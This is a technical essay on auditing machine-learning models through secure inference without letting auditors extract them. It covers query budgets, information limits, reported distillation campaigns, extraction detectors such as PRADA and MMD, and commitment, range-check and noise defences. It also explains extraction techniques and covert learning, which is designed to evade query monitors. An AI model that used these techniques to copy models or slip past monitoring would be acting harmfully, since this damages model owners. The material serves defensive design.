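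The owner of a linear classifier should still refuse this audit, because it extracts almost the entire model. The crossing points lie on the decision boundary, so the auditor can use them to recover the weights, as in the label-only attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The auditor misses only weights so small that the crossing lies beyond its search range.

Choosing queries is less promising for large networks. Yan and Zhang also prove a lower bound that depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is much larger than 1/ε², there is always some model and some population for which no method needs substantially fewer queries than random sampling. For a margin of ±2 percentage points, 1/ε² is 2,500, and a network with millions of weights almost certainly has a much larger VC dimension. The bound covers the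 worst case, so choosing queries may still help with a particular network. Their experiments used simple logistic regression models and budgets of 20 to 120 labels, and one of the two methods that choose queries usually had a lower error than random sampling.

An auditor can also choose queries without seeing individual answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the auditor submit one person from each group and receive only the differences between the model's answers. The average of these differences equals the difference in approval rates, no matter how the auditor pairs people. After 1,000 queries, this method usually estimated the largest difference between groups more accurately than random sampling or rebuilding the model, although rebuilding was essentially perfect when it succeeded.

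A secure protocol could easily return such differences, since the parties can subtract two answers while they are still in shares. But a difference can reveal both answers. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, a result of 1 means that the first person got a yes and the second a no, while a result of 0 shows only that the answers match. If the model approves half of each group and the answers are independent, half of the pairs reveal both labels, and a pair carries 1.5 bits on average instead of 2. Ajarra and Basu prove that finding a small set of these queries that identifies the model is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, though it may be easy for particular models.

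### Counting vectors instead of questions

The number of questions is the wrong thing to limit, as the example language model shows. An auditor needs 4,096 independent logit vectors to learn the span of its last layer.

Suppose the auditor asks multiple-choice questions and receives the full logits at one position for each. In an audit to ±2 points, the auditor receives 4,612 vectors, which passes the threshold. An audit to ±3 points needs only 2,050, which falls short of the threshold but still reveals about half of the span. The number of questions also depends on the formula used to calculate it. The normal approximation gives 2,401 questions for the ±2-point audit, well below the threshold, so an owner who wants to keep the last layer secret could reasonably ask the auditor to use that approximation.

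If the protocol instead returns logits at 40 positions per question, for example for every token of a short answer, 103 questions yield 4,120 vectors and pass the threshold. From 103 questions, the auditor could estimate the model's accuracy only to about ±13 points by Hoeffding's inequality, or ±10 by the normal approximation. At 40 positions per question, a contract that allowed "no more than 2,000 questions" would permit 80,000 vectors, nearly 20 times as many as the auditor needs for the span.

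A query budget should state how many score vectors the protocol may return and how many scores each contains. It should also limit the total number of evaluations, since even those that return only a label reveal something about the weights.

For multiple-choice questions, the owner can avoid the threshold by revealing only the scores for the four answer letters, which are all the auditor needs. Vectors with four entries span at most four dimensions, however many the auditor collects. This works only if the four tokens stay the same for every query.

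### The information ceiling

The number of bits that the outputs carry puts an upper limit on what an auditor can learn, whatever method it uses. If each query returns one of *K* labels, *n* queries have at most *K*ⁿ possible sequences of answers. For given random choices, an auditor's conclusions depend only on these answers, even if it uses each answer to choose the next question. It can't tell more than *K*ⁿ models apart, so the labels carry at most

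log₂ *K*ⁿ = *n* log₂ *K* bits

about the weights. For 10,000 queries on the 100-class classifier, this comes to 10,000 × 6.64, or about 66,400 bits. That is roughly eight kilobytes.

If the classifier has 11.7 million weights, like ResNet-18, and stores each in 32 bits, the weights take up 374 million bits. The labels could determine less than 0.02% of those bits. Exact recovery would take at least 56 million queries, about a tenth of the number Chen and Fan's share-shifting attack would use. Weights usually contain less information than their storage format allows, so the true minimum is probably lower. At 8 bits per weight, it would be about 14 million queries, still more than a thousand times the budget.

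An honest audit reveals less than the ceiling. The auditor knows the correct label for each picture, so it can usually predict the answer of a model that is right 90% of the time. Each label the model returns then reveals at most about 1.1 bits on average, and 10,000 labels reveal at most about 11,300 bits. To get close to the ceiling, the auditor would have to choose pictures for which it can't predict the model's answer.

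But the ceiling doesn't prevent an auditor from building a copy that behaves like the original. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) treats extraction as a form of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Its simplest example is a classifier with one feature that outputs "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. If the feature lies between 0 and 1, ten queries, each halving the interval, locate the threshold to within 1/1,024. The auditor has received only ten bits, so most of a threshold stored in 32 bits is still unknown. Yet if the inputs are spread evenly, the copy gives a wrong answer less than 0.1% of the time.

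Under certain assumptions about the data, and again leaving out some logarithmic factors, a learner with *d* features needs on the order of *d*/ε random examples to reach an error rate of ε, but only about *d* log(1/ε) if it chooses the examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues could copy most linear two-class classifiers from labels alone with 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. That is fewer queries than even the normal approximation requires for an audit to ±3 points. When the service gave random wrong answers at a fixed rate, copying took 36,500 queries, or $3.65.

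Adding errors in a more targeted way might let the owner allow more queries. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) examines a defence that flips labels near the decision boundary almost half the time. After 1,000 queries, honest users still got about 90% of the original answers, while copies agreed with the original model on about 62% of new inputs. A copier can close this gap with more queries, though, and in the paper's theoretical analysis of this kind of defence the two percentages end up equal. An error rate of 10% would also ruin an audit with a ±2-point margin unless the auditor could correct for it.

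Large models are easier to copy than their size suggests because a copier can start from an existing model. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, a copy that started from the same public model as the original recovered 96% of the original's maths skill from 2,000 written answers. An audit to ±3 points returns 2,050 answers. If each answer had 100 tokens, the answers would carry at most 3.1 million bits, or about 0.003% of the bits in the example language model's weights at 16 bits per weight. That is far too little to recover the weights, but it may be enough to teach another model a narrow skill.

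### How large real copying campaigns are

AI companies have published figures that suggest how many answers a determined copier collects. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. They collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger campaigns. Google counted over 100,000 requests in one campaign against its Gemini model, according to an NBC News report cited by The Decoder.

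| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges (more than) | Compared with a ±1-point audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 8,200 times |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 1,200 times |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 700 times |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 660 times |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 180 times |
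| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 180 times |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 22 times |
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 8 times |
| Not named, against Gemini | Not given | 100,000 | 5 times |

Even the smallest campaign is several times larger than an audit of 18,445 questions. At BumbleBee's speed, 100,000 answers of 100 tokens would take more than 260 years if the parties generated them one after another.

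The gap is less reassuring for an owner than it might seem, because these laboratories took as many exchanges as they could get, and their totals are weak evidence of how many they needed. Some of the exchanges also had other purposes. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them the replies. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

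A distiller also concentrates its queries on what it wants to learn. Anthropic describes tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A broad audit with 50 questions on each of 100 subjects is probably a poor training set for any of them, while 5,000 detailed programming tasks with complete solutions could be a good one. So the owner should negotiate the length and subject of the answers, as well as their number, when an audit returns text.

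### Enforcing the limit

The owner can enforce a query budget without seeing any inputs. The auditor can't run the model without the owner, so the owner knows how many evaluations have been run, how long each prompt was and how many output values were released.

Single-use preprocessing, such as Beaver triples and garbled circuits, makes the limit harder to exceed by accident. For an audit of 4,612 pictures, the owner can prepare 4,612 sets plus a small reserve. When they run out, the server can't answer another query until someone at the company authorises more. After the audit, the owner deletes its halves of any unused sets, which makes the auditor's halves useless. If a trusted third party supplies the material, as Fang and colleagues suggest for the keys in CRISP, it can also keep the official count.

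The contract has to cover failed connections. A session could count against the budget as soon as the owner has sent its shares of the output. If the connection fails earlier, the auditor has seen only masked values and can repeat the session. If the owner uses authenticated shares and a session fails the check, though, the owner should count the session and find out why the shares didn't match before the audit continues.

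A session can contain more than one query. Under fully homomorphic encryption, some systems process thousands of images together in the same ciphertexts. The owner then has to count the slots in the ciphertext or fix how many it will fill in its reply. An auditor of a language model can similarly put several questions in one prompt, which is harmless if the budget counts the positions at which the protocol returns an output.

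Counting also helps the auditor, because an owner who doesn't see the results can't wait for a run of bad answers and then declare the query budget exhausted. The auditor should still insist on a fixed number of queries in advance, because the owner may guess from outside events that the audit is going badly.

### Several auditors and several versions

A separate budget for each auditor doesn't protect the model if auditors share their results. Two audits to ±3 points with full logits return 2,050 vectors each, so both auditors can stay within their own limits and together hold 4,100, just past the threshold of 4,096. If both sets of files leak, someone else could combine them without the auditors conspiring.

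Commercial services face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic found a single network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so banning one account achieved little. In an audit, the model's owner knows who the auditors are but usually can't tell whether they exchange files. It should therefore keep one running total of the model's outputs and assume that a single party collects them all. If customers can also query the model, the total should include their outputs.

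A total of this kind eventually runs out. The owner can then offer later auditors a smaller output, such as labels or a final score. Auditors who want to check the same thing could also agree on one test set and share the results, though they would no longer be independent of one another.

Repeated audits of different versions can be cheaper than the first. If the auditor puts the same questions to the old and the new version, only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Let *q* be their share. By the normal approximation, the auditor needs

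*n* ≥ 1.96² × *q* / ε²

questions. If *q* is 10%, 961 questions are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within ±2 points. Using a different random set for each version could take 4,802 questions per version. The auditor has to keep the questions secret between the audits.

The owner shouldn't reset the total just because the model has a new version number. Fine-tuning often changes a language model's last layer only slightly, so vectors from the new version lie close to the span of the old ones, and the auditor can combine the two sets. If the owner trained the new model from scratch, the old vectors are of little use and resetting the total makes sense. New versions also attract copiers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

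An auditor might want to avoid repeated audits by choosing queries whose results would also hold for later versions of the model. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its result stays accurate for every model that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. Such an audit can take far more queries. In one of their examples, a group has *n* members and the model could treat each of them in any way. A few random queries are enough to estimate the difference in approval rates between groups to within 25 percentage points, but a manipulation-proof audit has to query a number of people proportional to *n*, because the owner could change the model's answers for anyone the auditor didn't query.

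Ajarra and Basu point out that requiring an updated model to give the same answers as before can also restrict the owner more than necessary. A new model might treat the groups just as fairly while giving many individuals different answers. Testing the new version again usually makes more sense.

### Audit and extraction compared

The table compares an audit accurate to ±2 points at 95% confidence with what extraction requires. The audit figures use Hoeffding's inequality, and the normal approximation would roughly halve most of them. "Image classifier" means a 100-class network with 11.7 million weights, and the ceilings assume 8 bits per weight.

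| Model and output | Audit need | Extraction need |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with 784 pixels, all logits | 4,612 queries | 785 queries for every weight |
| Linear classifier with two classes, label only | 4,612 queries | About 900 queries for a close copy |
| Image classifier, all logits | 4,612 queries | About 117,000 queries if the auditor shifts shares; no demonstrated attack on a network this deep if it follows the protocol |
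| Image classifier, label only | 4,612 queries, or 18,446 to compare two groups | 536 million queries if the auditor shifts shares; at least 14 million by the information ceiling |
| Image classifier, confidence range and right or wrong | At least 11,990 queries for ±5 points in each of ten ranges | At least 22 million queries by the information ceiling |
| Image classifier, right or wrong | 4,612 queries | At least 94 million queries by the information ceiling |
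| Language model, all logits | 4,612 vectors | About 4,100 vectors for the hidden width and the span of the last layer |
| Language model, one log-probability of a chosen token | 4,612 values | 17.6 million values for the hidden width |
| Language model, generated text | 4,612 answers | 2,000 answers for one skill of a very small model; no known way to recover all the weights |
| Either model, final score only | 4,612 evaluations, one returned number | No known attack; each audit returns about 12 bits |

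## Limiting misuse of queries the owner cannot see

A query budget limits the number of queries an auditor can make but doesn't restrict their content. Companies that run ordinary AI services also inspect queries and block customers whose queries look like an attempt to copy the model. Under secure inference, the owner can't do this because it receives only ciphertexts and random-looking shares. The owner can recover some of this protection if the auditor fixes its test set in advance, proves some property of the inputs, or reveals a few of them afterwards. Each of these measures requires the auditor to give up some secrecy or some freedom in choosing queries.

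### How services detect extraction

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, presented an early detector that works for many kinds of model. It doesn't judge single queries, but looks at how far apart a customer's queries are:

1. For each new picture, the service measures the distance to the nearest earlier picture that the model put in the same class.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean.
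3. It runs the Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that is low if the distances don't follow a bell curve.
4. If the number falls below a threshold, the service raises an alarm.

Distances between ordinary customers' pictures roughly follow a bell curve, but distances between pictures sent by someone copying the model often don't, because the copier makes many of them the same way. One well-known attack moves every pixel up or down by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of a digit has 784 pixels, so most altered pictures are about √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 from their originals, and the distances cluster around that value.

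PRADA detected this attack on a digit classifier after 120 queries, only 20 of which were altered pictures. It needed 5,560 queries to detect an attack that began with 5,000 random pictures. On a traffic-sign classifier, PRADA missed one attack at the setting that gave no false alarms, because the attack's larger steps happened to fit the bell curve. A stricter setting detected that attack but also raised many false alarms for a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

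A copier who knows how PRADA works can add filler queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many filler queries as useful ones. A copier can also use ordinary pictures, as the KnockoffNets attack does. It copies a model with pictures from an unrelated collection, such as clothes for a digit classifier, and *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA is not sensitive to it.

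For language models, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a whole batch of prompts with past traffic. An encoder turns each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

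If both come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. The service sets the threshold by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested this on batches of 1,500 prompts and compared it with six other methods, which they adapted to the same task. The table includes two of the six, SEAT and PRADA:

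| Detector | False alarms | Caught, 5% attack prompts | Caught, 10% attack prompts | Caught, attack prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Real traffic is messier than the datasets in this test. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) ran an MMD detector on a year of real chat logs. The detector raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, although its threshold was meant to allow 1%.

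### How much the owner loses

Monitoring has caught real copiers. Anthropic found the 24,000 fraudulent accounts described earlier, and it reported in September that it had disrupted further distillation between December 2025 and August 2026. Many campaigns are crude. According to Khilar, the largest one Anthropic has reported was detected because all its accounts used the same fixed prompt.

Khilar also simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts split questions from a maths training set between them. On 17 weeks of chat logs not used in the design, the monitors caught 86% to 100% of these campaigns, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. The copier's small student model gained 10.4 points on a maths benchmark from 3,000 undisguised queries, but at most 4.4 points from a campaign that escaped every detector.

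These results come from one small student model and one benchmark. Hiding had no downside for another student, which already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the traffic in each test. When copiers' accounts made up 2.5% of traffic or less, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive.

Some copiers are much harder to spot. One service that Khilar describes forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. An advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describes companies that spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them.

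An audit doesn't have this problem, because the owner knows who the auditor is and has no accounts to link. The owner only has to decide whether one client's questions are a test or an attempt to copy the model, but detectors are bad at telling the two apart. Khilar simulated honest customers who ran a public maths benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts. The monitor flagged these customers in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged distillation. A benchmark, like a training set, is a narrow set of questions that differs from everyday traffic.

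The owner of a language model therefore probably loses little by not seeing the questions. A detector would flag many honest audits, and a person who read the questions might do no better, since good test problems also make good training problems. A detector also would not help against an auditor who works out the span of the last layer, because ordinary prompts are enough for that.

The owner of an image classifier loses more by not being able to see queries. The exact attacks on ReLU networks need thousands of nearly identical pictures, which PRADA should detect within a few hundred queries and a person would notice at a glance.

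### Extraction that no monitor can recognise

In some cases a copier can hide its purpose from every efficient monitor. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, consider a learner who queries an unknown function while an observer sees every query and every answer. They call an algorithm a covert learning algorithm if it meets two conditions:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the learner's copy is within ε of the lowest error possible for the type of model the learner is using.
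- An efficient simulator that receives only random examples of the function can produce queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real ones.

The observer learns nothing beyond what it could have learned from some random examples. This guarantee is useful only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries.

A parity function, for example, adds up a secret subset of its input bits and returns 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Someone who can choose the inputs can find the subset by testing one bit at a time. If the inputs are random but every answer is correct, they can still find it by solving linear equations. If the inputs are random and some answers are randomly wrong, nobody knows an efficient method, and the *learning parity with noise* (LPN) assumption is that none exists.

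Suppose that a function of three bits adds up the first and the third. The learner wants to know its value at 100, which shows whether the first bit counts, but doesn't want to send that query openly:

1. The learner queries two random inputs, 011 and 110, and gets 1 for both.
2. It adds them bit by bit without carrying, which gives the mask 101.
3. It adds the mask to the real query, 100, and sends the result, 001. The answer is 1.
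4. The answers for the two random inputs add up to 2, which is even, so the mask contributed 0. The learner concludes that the function's value at 100 is 1 and that the first bit counts.

In a realistic case, the learner starts with as many random inputs as each input has bits and secretly chooses which ones to combine into each mask. An observer could still use algebra to check whether a masked query hides a particular question, so the learner also flips a few random bits of each mask. This turns the observer's task into the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. A flip can spoil the learner's result only if it hits a bit the parity uses, so the method works for parities that use few of their bits.

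Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible for such parities under a low-noise version of the assumption. They prove the same for polynomial-size decision trees under a stronger version, in which even some algorithms slower than polynomial time fail. They name PRADA-style monitoring as a defence that covert learning would evade.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) extends this to a general limit. An observational defence is meant to identify copiers from the distribution of their queries. It is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches copiers before they succeed. If the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can represent, even if only a basic form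 of completeness is required.

These theorems cover decision trees, so they don't show that anyone can copy the 32-layer classifier unnoticed. The masked queries also look like random bits, and an image service that received pictures of random pixels would have good reason to be suspicious. Karchmer extends the attack to other inputs whose features vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and the extension only covers models that depend on very few of the features. Still, the theorems mean that an owner can't expect a general guarantee from a detector, and Khilar's results fit with this. One monitor caught copiers in 50% to 96% of weeks even when they mixed ordinary prompts into their questions, but the campaign designed to be hardest to detect escaped every monitor.

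### Committing to the test set

An auditor can fix all its questions before the audit without showing them to the owner. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns any input into a short string in such a way that nobody can find two inputs with the same string. For a test with four questions, the auditor draws a random number *r* for each, so that the owner can't test guesses, and computes

*h*₁ = *H*(*Q*₁, *r*₁), and likewise *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄

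*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The auditor sends the root to the owner. To show later that *h*₃ belongs to the test, the auditor reveals *h*₃ and its neighbouring hashes, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, and the owner checks that they produce the same root. A test of 4,612 questions requires 13 neighbouring hashes instead of two.

The auditor announces *h*₃ before the third query, and a garbled circuit checks that the hidden picture and its random number produce *h*₃. The owner then crosses *h*₃ off, so the auditor can't use that query twice. This step also needs authenticated shares, because otherwise the auditor could give one picture to the hash check and another to the network.

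The check takes fairly little computation. SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes about 22,600 AND gates for every 64 bytes, so hashing a 32 × 32 pixel colour picture takes about 1.1 million. One early layer of the classifier, with 65,536 ReLUs, takes 10.6 million at SIMC 2.0's 161 gates per ReLU.

Requiring the auditor to choose all queries in advance protects the owner against adaptive attacks, in which the auditor uses earlier answers to choose later queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive querying as a way for attackers to use fewer queries. In the earlier example of a classifier with one feature and a secret threshold, ten adaptive queries located the threshold to within 1/1,024. Without adaptive queries, the auditor needs 1,023 to reach the same precision.

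If the owner lets the auditor commit in two batches, most of this protection disappears. A first batch of 31 evenly spaced queries narrows the interval to 1/32, and a second batch of 31 narrows it to 1/1,024. The auditor then needs only 62 queries, so the contract should fix the number of batches as well as the number of queries.

The searches for critical points and decision boundaries in ReLU networks are also adaptive, so requiring the auditor to commit to queries in advance would make them much harder. A commitment does not prevent attacks that use a fixed list of queries, such as solving equations to recover a linear classifier from its scores, applying the rank argument to language models, or training a copy on written answers. Karchmer's covert attacks are also non-adaptive, so an auditor could commit to all the queries they require.

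The auditor gives up follow-up questions. If the model gives dangerous advice about one chemical, the auditor can't then ask about related ones. The auditor also can't hold a conversation in which each message depends on the last reply. For a standard benchmark, the auditor loses almost nothing and can later prove that it didn't pick its questions after seeing the results.

### Signed inputs and range checks

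A commitment shows that the test set is fixed, but not that it is an ordinary test. A data source that both sides trust, such as a hospital or a benchmark organisation, could vouch for that by inspecting the pictures, or supplying them itself, and signing the root of the hash tree. The owner can check this one signature without any cryptography inside the protocol.

If an outside source signs the test pictures, the owner knows that they are, for example, real scans and not thousands of variations on one scan. The owner should also ask the source to draw the sample at random, because an auditor who picks from a large pool of real scans could still choose the most revealing ones. The auditor has to share its test set with the source, which might leak it, and can't include questions it wrote itself unless the source agrees to sign them. Signing therefore suits a test of medical accuracy much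 better than a search for unexpected failures.

A range check needs no third party. Suppose that every pixel has to be a whole number from 0 to 255. The auditor writes each pixel as eight bits, for example 200 = 128 + 64 + 8, and proves that every bit *b* satisfies

*b* × *b* = *b*

In arithmetic modulo a prime, only 0 and 1 satisfy b² = b, so this equation checks that b is a bit. A picture with 3,072 eight-bit colour values has 24,576 bits. The auditor can prove these equations in zero knowledge, or the two parties can check the range of each value with comparisons inside the protocol. The picture needs 6,144 comparisons, two per value, which is less than a tenth of the number of ReLUs in the early layer.

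This check blocks huge or fractional inputs. The attacks on ReLU networks rely on very small steps around a critical point, but the smallest step now allowed is 1/255 of the brightness range, which may cross other neurons' boundaries. In a language model, a similar check can ensure that each input is one of the 32,000 real tokens, not a blend of several. The auditor gives up very little, except for tests that need such blends. But the image check still allows random noise and a series of pictures that each differ by one brightness level.

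### Running a detector on hidden queries

The two sides could also run a detector without showing the queries to the owner, who would learn only whether it raised an alarm. For PRADA, the auditor can compute the distances itself, because the pictures are its own, and then prove the result in zero knowledge. An audit of 4,612 pictures has about 10.6 million pairs, and comparing them all takes 33 billion multiplications. That is about as many as running the classifier on 27 pictures, if each of its 32 layers takes 37.7 million. Proving a multiplication takes more work than doing it, but PRADA compares only pictures in the same class, which removes most of the pairs.

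An MMD detector needs more computation because it also uses the owner's past traffic, which the auditor may not see. Liu and colleagues used 20 reference batches and four versions of the similarity measure. With those settings, a batch of 1,500 prompts requires about 185 million exponentials, which equals the number of activation functions the example language model computes in its feed-forward layers for about 520 tokens. The parties would also have to run the encoder under protection.

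The auditor reveals only the yes-or-no result, but a dishonest owner could choose its inputs so that this result exposes the test's topic. If the owner entered prompts about weapons as its "past traffic", the absence of an alarm would suggest that the test was about weapons. The two sides should therefore agree on the detector and the reference data before the auditor commits to its questions. Khilar's benchmark result also suggests that everyday chat traffic is the wrong reference for an audit, and that other benchmarks would make a fairer comparison.

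A detector could also measure how much the answers reveal instead of how odd the questions look. Ajarra and Basu start from a list of possible models and count how many still fit the answers. If an audit narrows 1,000 candidates down to 20, it has revealed log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.64 bits. This method requires running every candidate on every question, so it is practical for a short list of simple models but not for large networks.

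Hash checks, range checks and hidden detectors all use standard cryptographic tools, but the figures given here for them are operation counts, not timings from a working audit system. An owner should therefore treat all three as proposals and ask for a prototype before relying on them.

### Opening a random sample afterwards

Instead of checking every query, the two sides can open a few after the audit. They draw the sample together, so that neither controls it, and the auditor reveals those questions with their hashes. If a fraction *f* of the queries is improper and the sample contains *s* queries, the chance of catching at least one is about

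1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

| Improper queries | 50 opened | 100 opened | 300 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of including an improper query, the sample needs about 3/*f* queries, where *f* is the fraction of queries that are improper. Sampling works well against extraction, which takes many queries. If an auditor used 900 of 4,612 queries to copy a linear classifier from its labels, *f* would be 19.5%, and a sample of 14 would be enough. Sampling works badly against an auditor who needs only one improper query, for example to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Opening 300 of the 4,612 queries would give only a 6.5% chance of finding that query.

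The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every improper query. If the inspector recognises only one in five, *f* falls to 3.9% and the sample must grow from 14 to 76. The check fails completely against covert learning, because even someone who sees all the queries can't tell them from random ones.

The auditor can't use the opened questions as secret tests again, though losing 14 of 4,612 hardly matters. If the auditor must keep every question secret, a trusted third party can inspect the sample and report only whether it found anything improper. Like the spot checks on the auditor's messages described earlier, inspecting a sample can deter cheating but can't undo it.

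*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar check in the opposite direction, with the client checking the server. The client mixes its own inputs with public samples whose correct answers it knows. The server can't tell which are which, so the client is likely to notice wrong answers if the server uses a worse model or breaks the protocol. Dong and colleagues report that this is 48 times faster than an earlier protocol with full protection against malicious servers, and uses 31 times less traffic. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, inference took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of traffic over a wide-area connection.

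An auditor could use *Fusion* to catch a dishonest owner, but the owner can't use the same method against the auditor because it can't add its own queries to the auditor's test. The owner therefore depends on the auditor to reveal some of the test queries.

### Adding noise to the outputs

An owner can also make each answer less informative by adding noise, without seeing the query. The protocol has to generate the noise, because an auditor who knew it could subtract it. Suppose the audit returns a right-or-wrong bit, and the two sides agree to flip it 10% of the time. Each party secretly enters a digit from 0 to 9, and the protocol adds the digits and flips the bit if the sum ends in 0. As long as one party picks its digit at random, the other can't influence the flip, and neither finds out whether it happened.

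An honest auditor can correct for this. If the true accuracy is *p* and the bit flips with probability *q*, the measured accuracy is on average

*m* = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*

so *p* = (*m* − *q*)/(1 − 2*q*). A model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time, and (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 gives 90% again. But the correction also magnifies the sampling error. By the normal approximation, a margin of ±2 points now takes about 2,215 queries instead of 865.

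A copier can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. With five repeats the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time, and with nine repeats 0.09%. Each added repeat cuts the error by a roughly constant factor, so the number of repeats needed per question grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove more generally that randomised answers increase the number of queries needed for extraction by only a logarithmic factor.

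If the owner allows more queries to make up for the noise, the audit may reveal more than a shorter one without noise. A copier that repeats each question nine times gets 246 clean answers from 2,215 queries, compared with 865 in the shorter audit. But a more efficient copier could combine noisy answers to different questions. A one-bit answer that is flipped 10% of the time can carry up to 0.53 bits of information, so 2,215 of them can carry about 1,180 bits, compared with at most 865 bits from the 865 clean answers.

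Noise on scores averages away in the same way. In the earlier two-pixel example, the auditor found the weight of 3 by subtracting one score from another. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference has noise of about 1.4. If the auditor repeats both queries 200 times, the noise in the average difference falls to 0.1.

To stop this, the protocol could derive the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same picture gets the same noise each time. The auditor can respond by changing one pixel by one brightness level, which usually leaves the model's answer almost the same but produces new noise. Some services change the scores but keep the top-scoring label the same, so that honest users still get the right label. *D-ADD* points out that this gives almost no protection against a copier who uses only the label.

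Noise can hurt honest users more than copiers. Xian and colleagues tried two distortions on a simple classifier of points in three dimensions. With the first, honest users got the original answer 86% of the time, but a copy trained on the distorted answers agreed with the original 92% of the time. With the second distortion and a different choice of queries, the figures were 98% and 90%. The copier did better in the first case partly because its queries fell evenly on both sides of the decision boundary. Under secure inference, the owner can't see where the queries fall and so can't adapt the noise to them.

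RobPI already uses noise in secure inference, but its designers measured the noise's effect on an attack that manipulates outputs, not on extraction.

Noise is probably best added to the final score. If the protocol returns only the number of correct answers out of 4,612, noise with a standard deviation of 20 changes the measured accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, well within a margin of ±2 points. The noise also protects single answers. Without it, an auditor could run two audits that differed in one question and, if it already knew the model's result on the replaced question, work out the result on the new one from the two totals. With the noise, the auditor would have to repeat each audit about 12,800 times to reduce the error in the difference to a quarter of a question.
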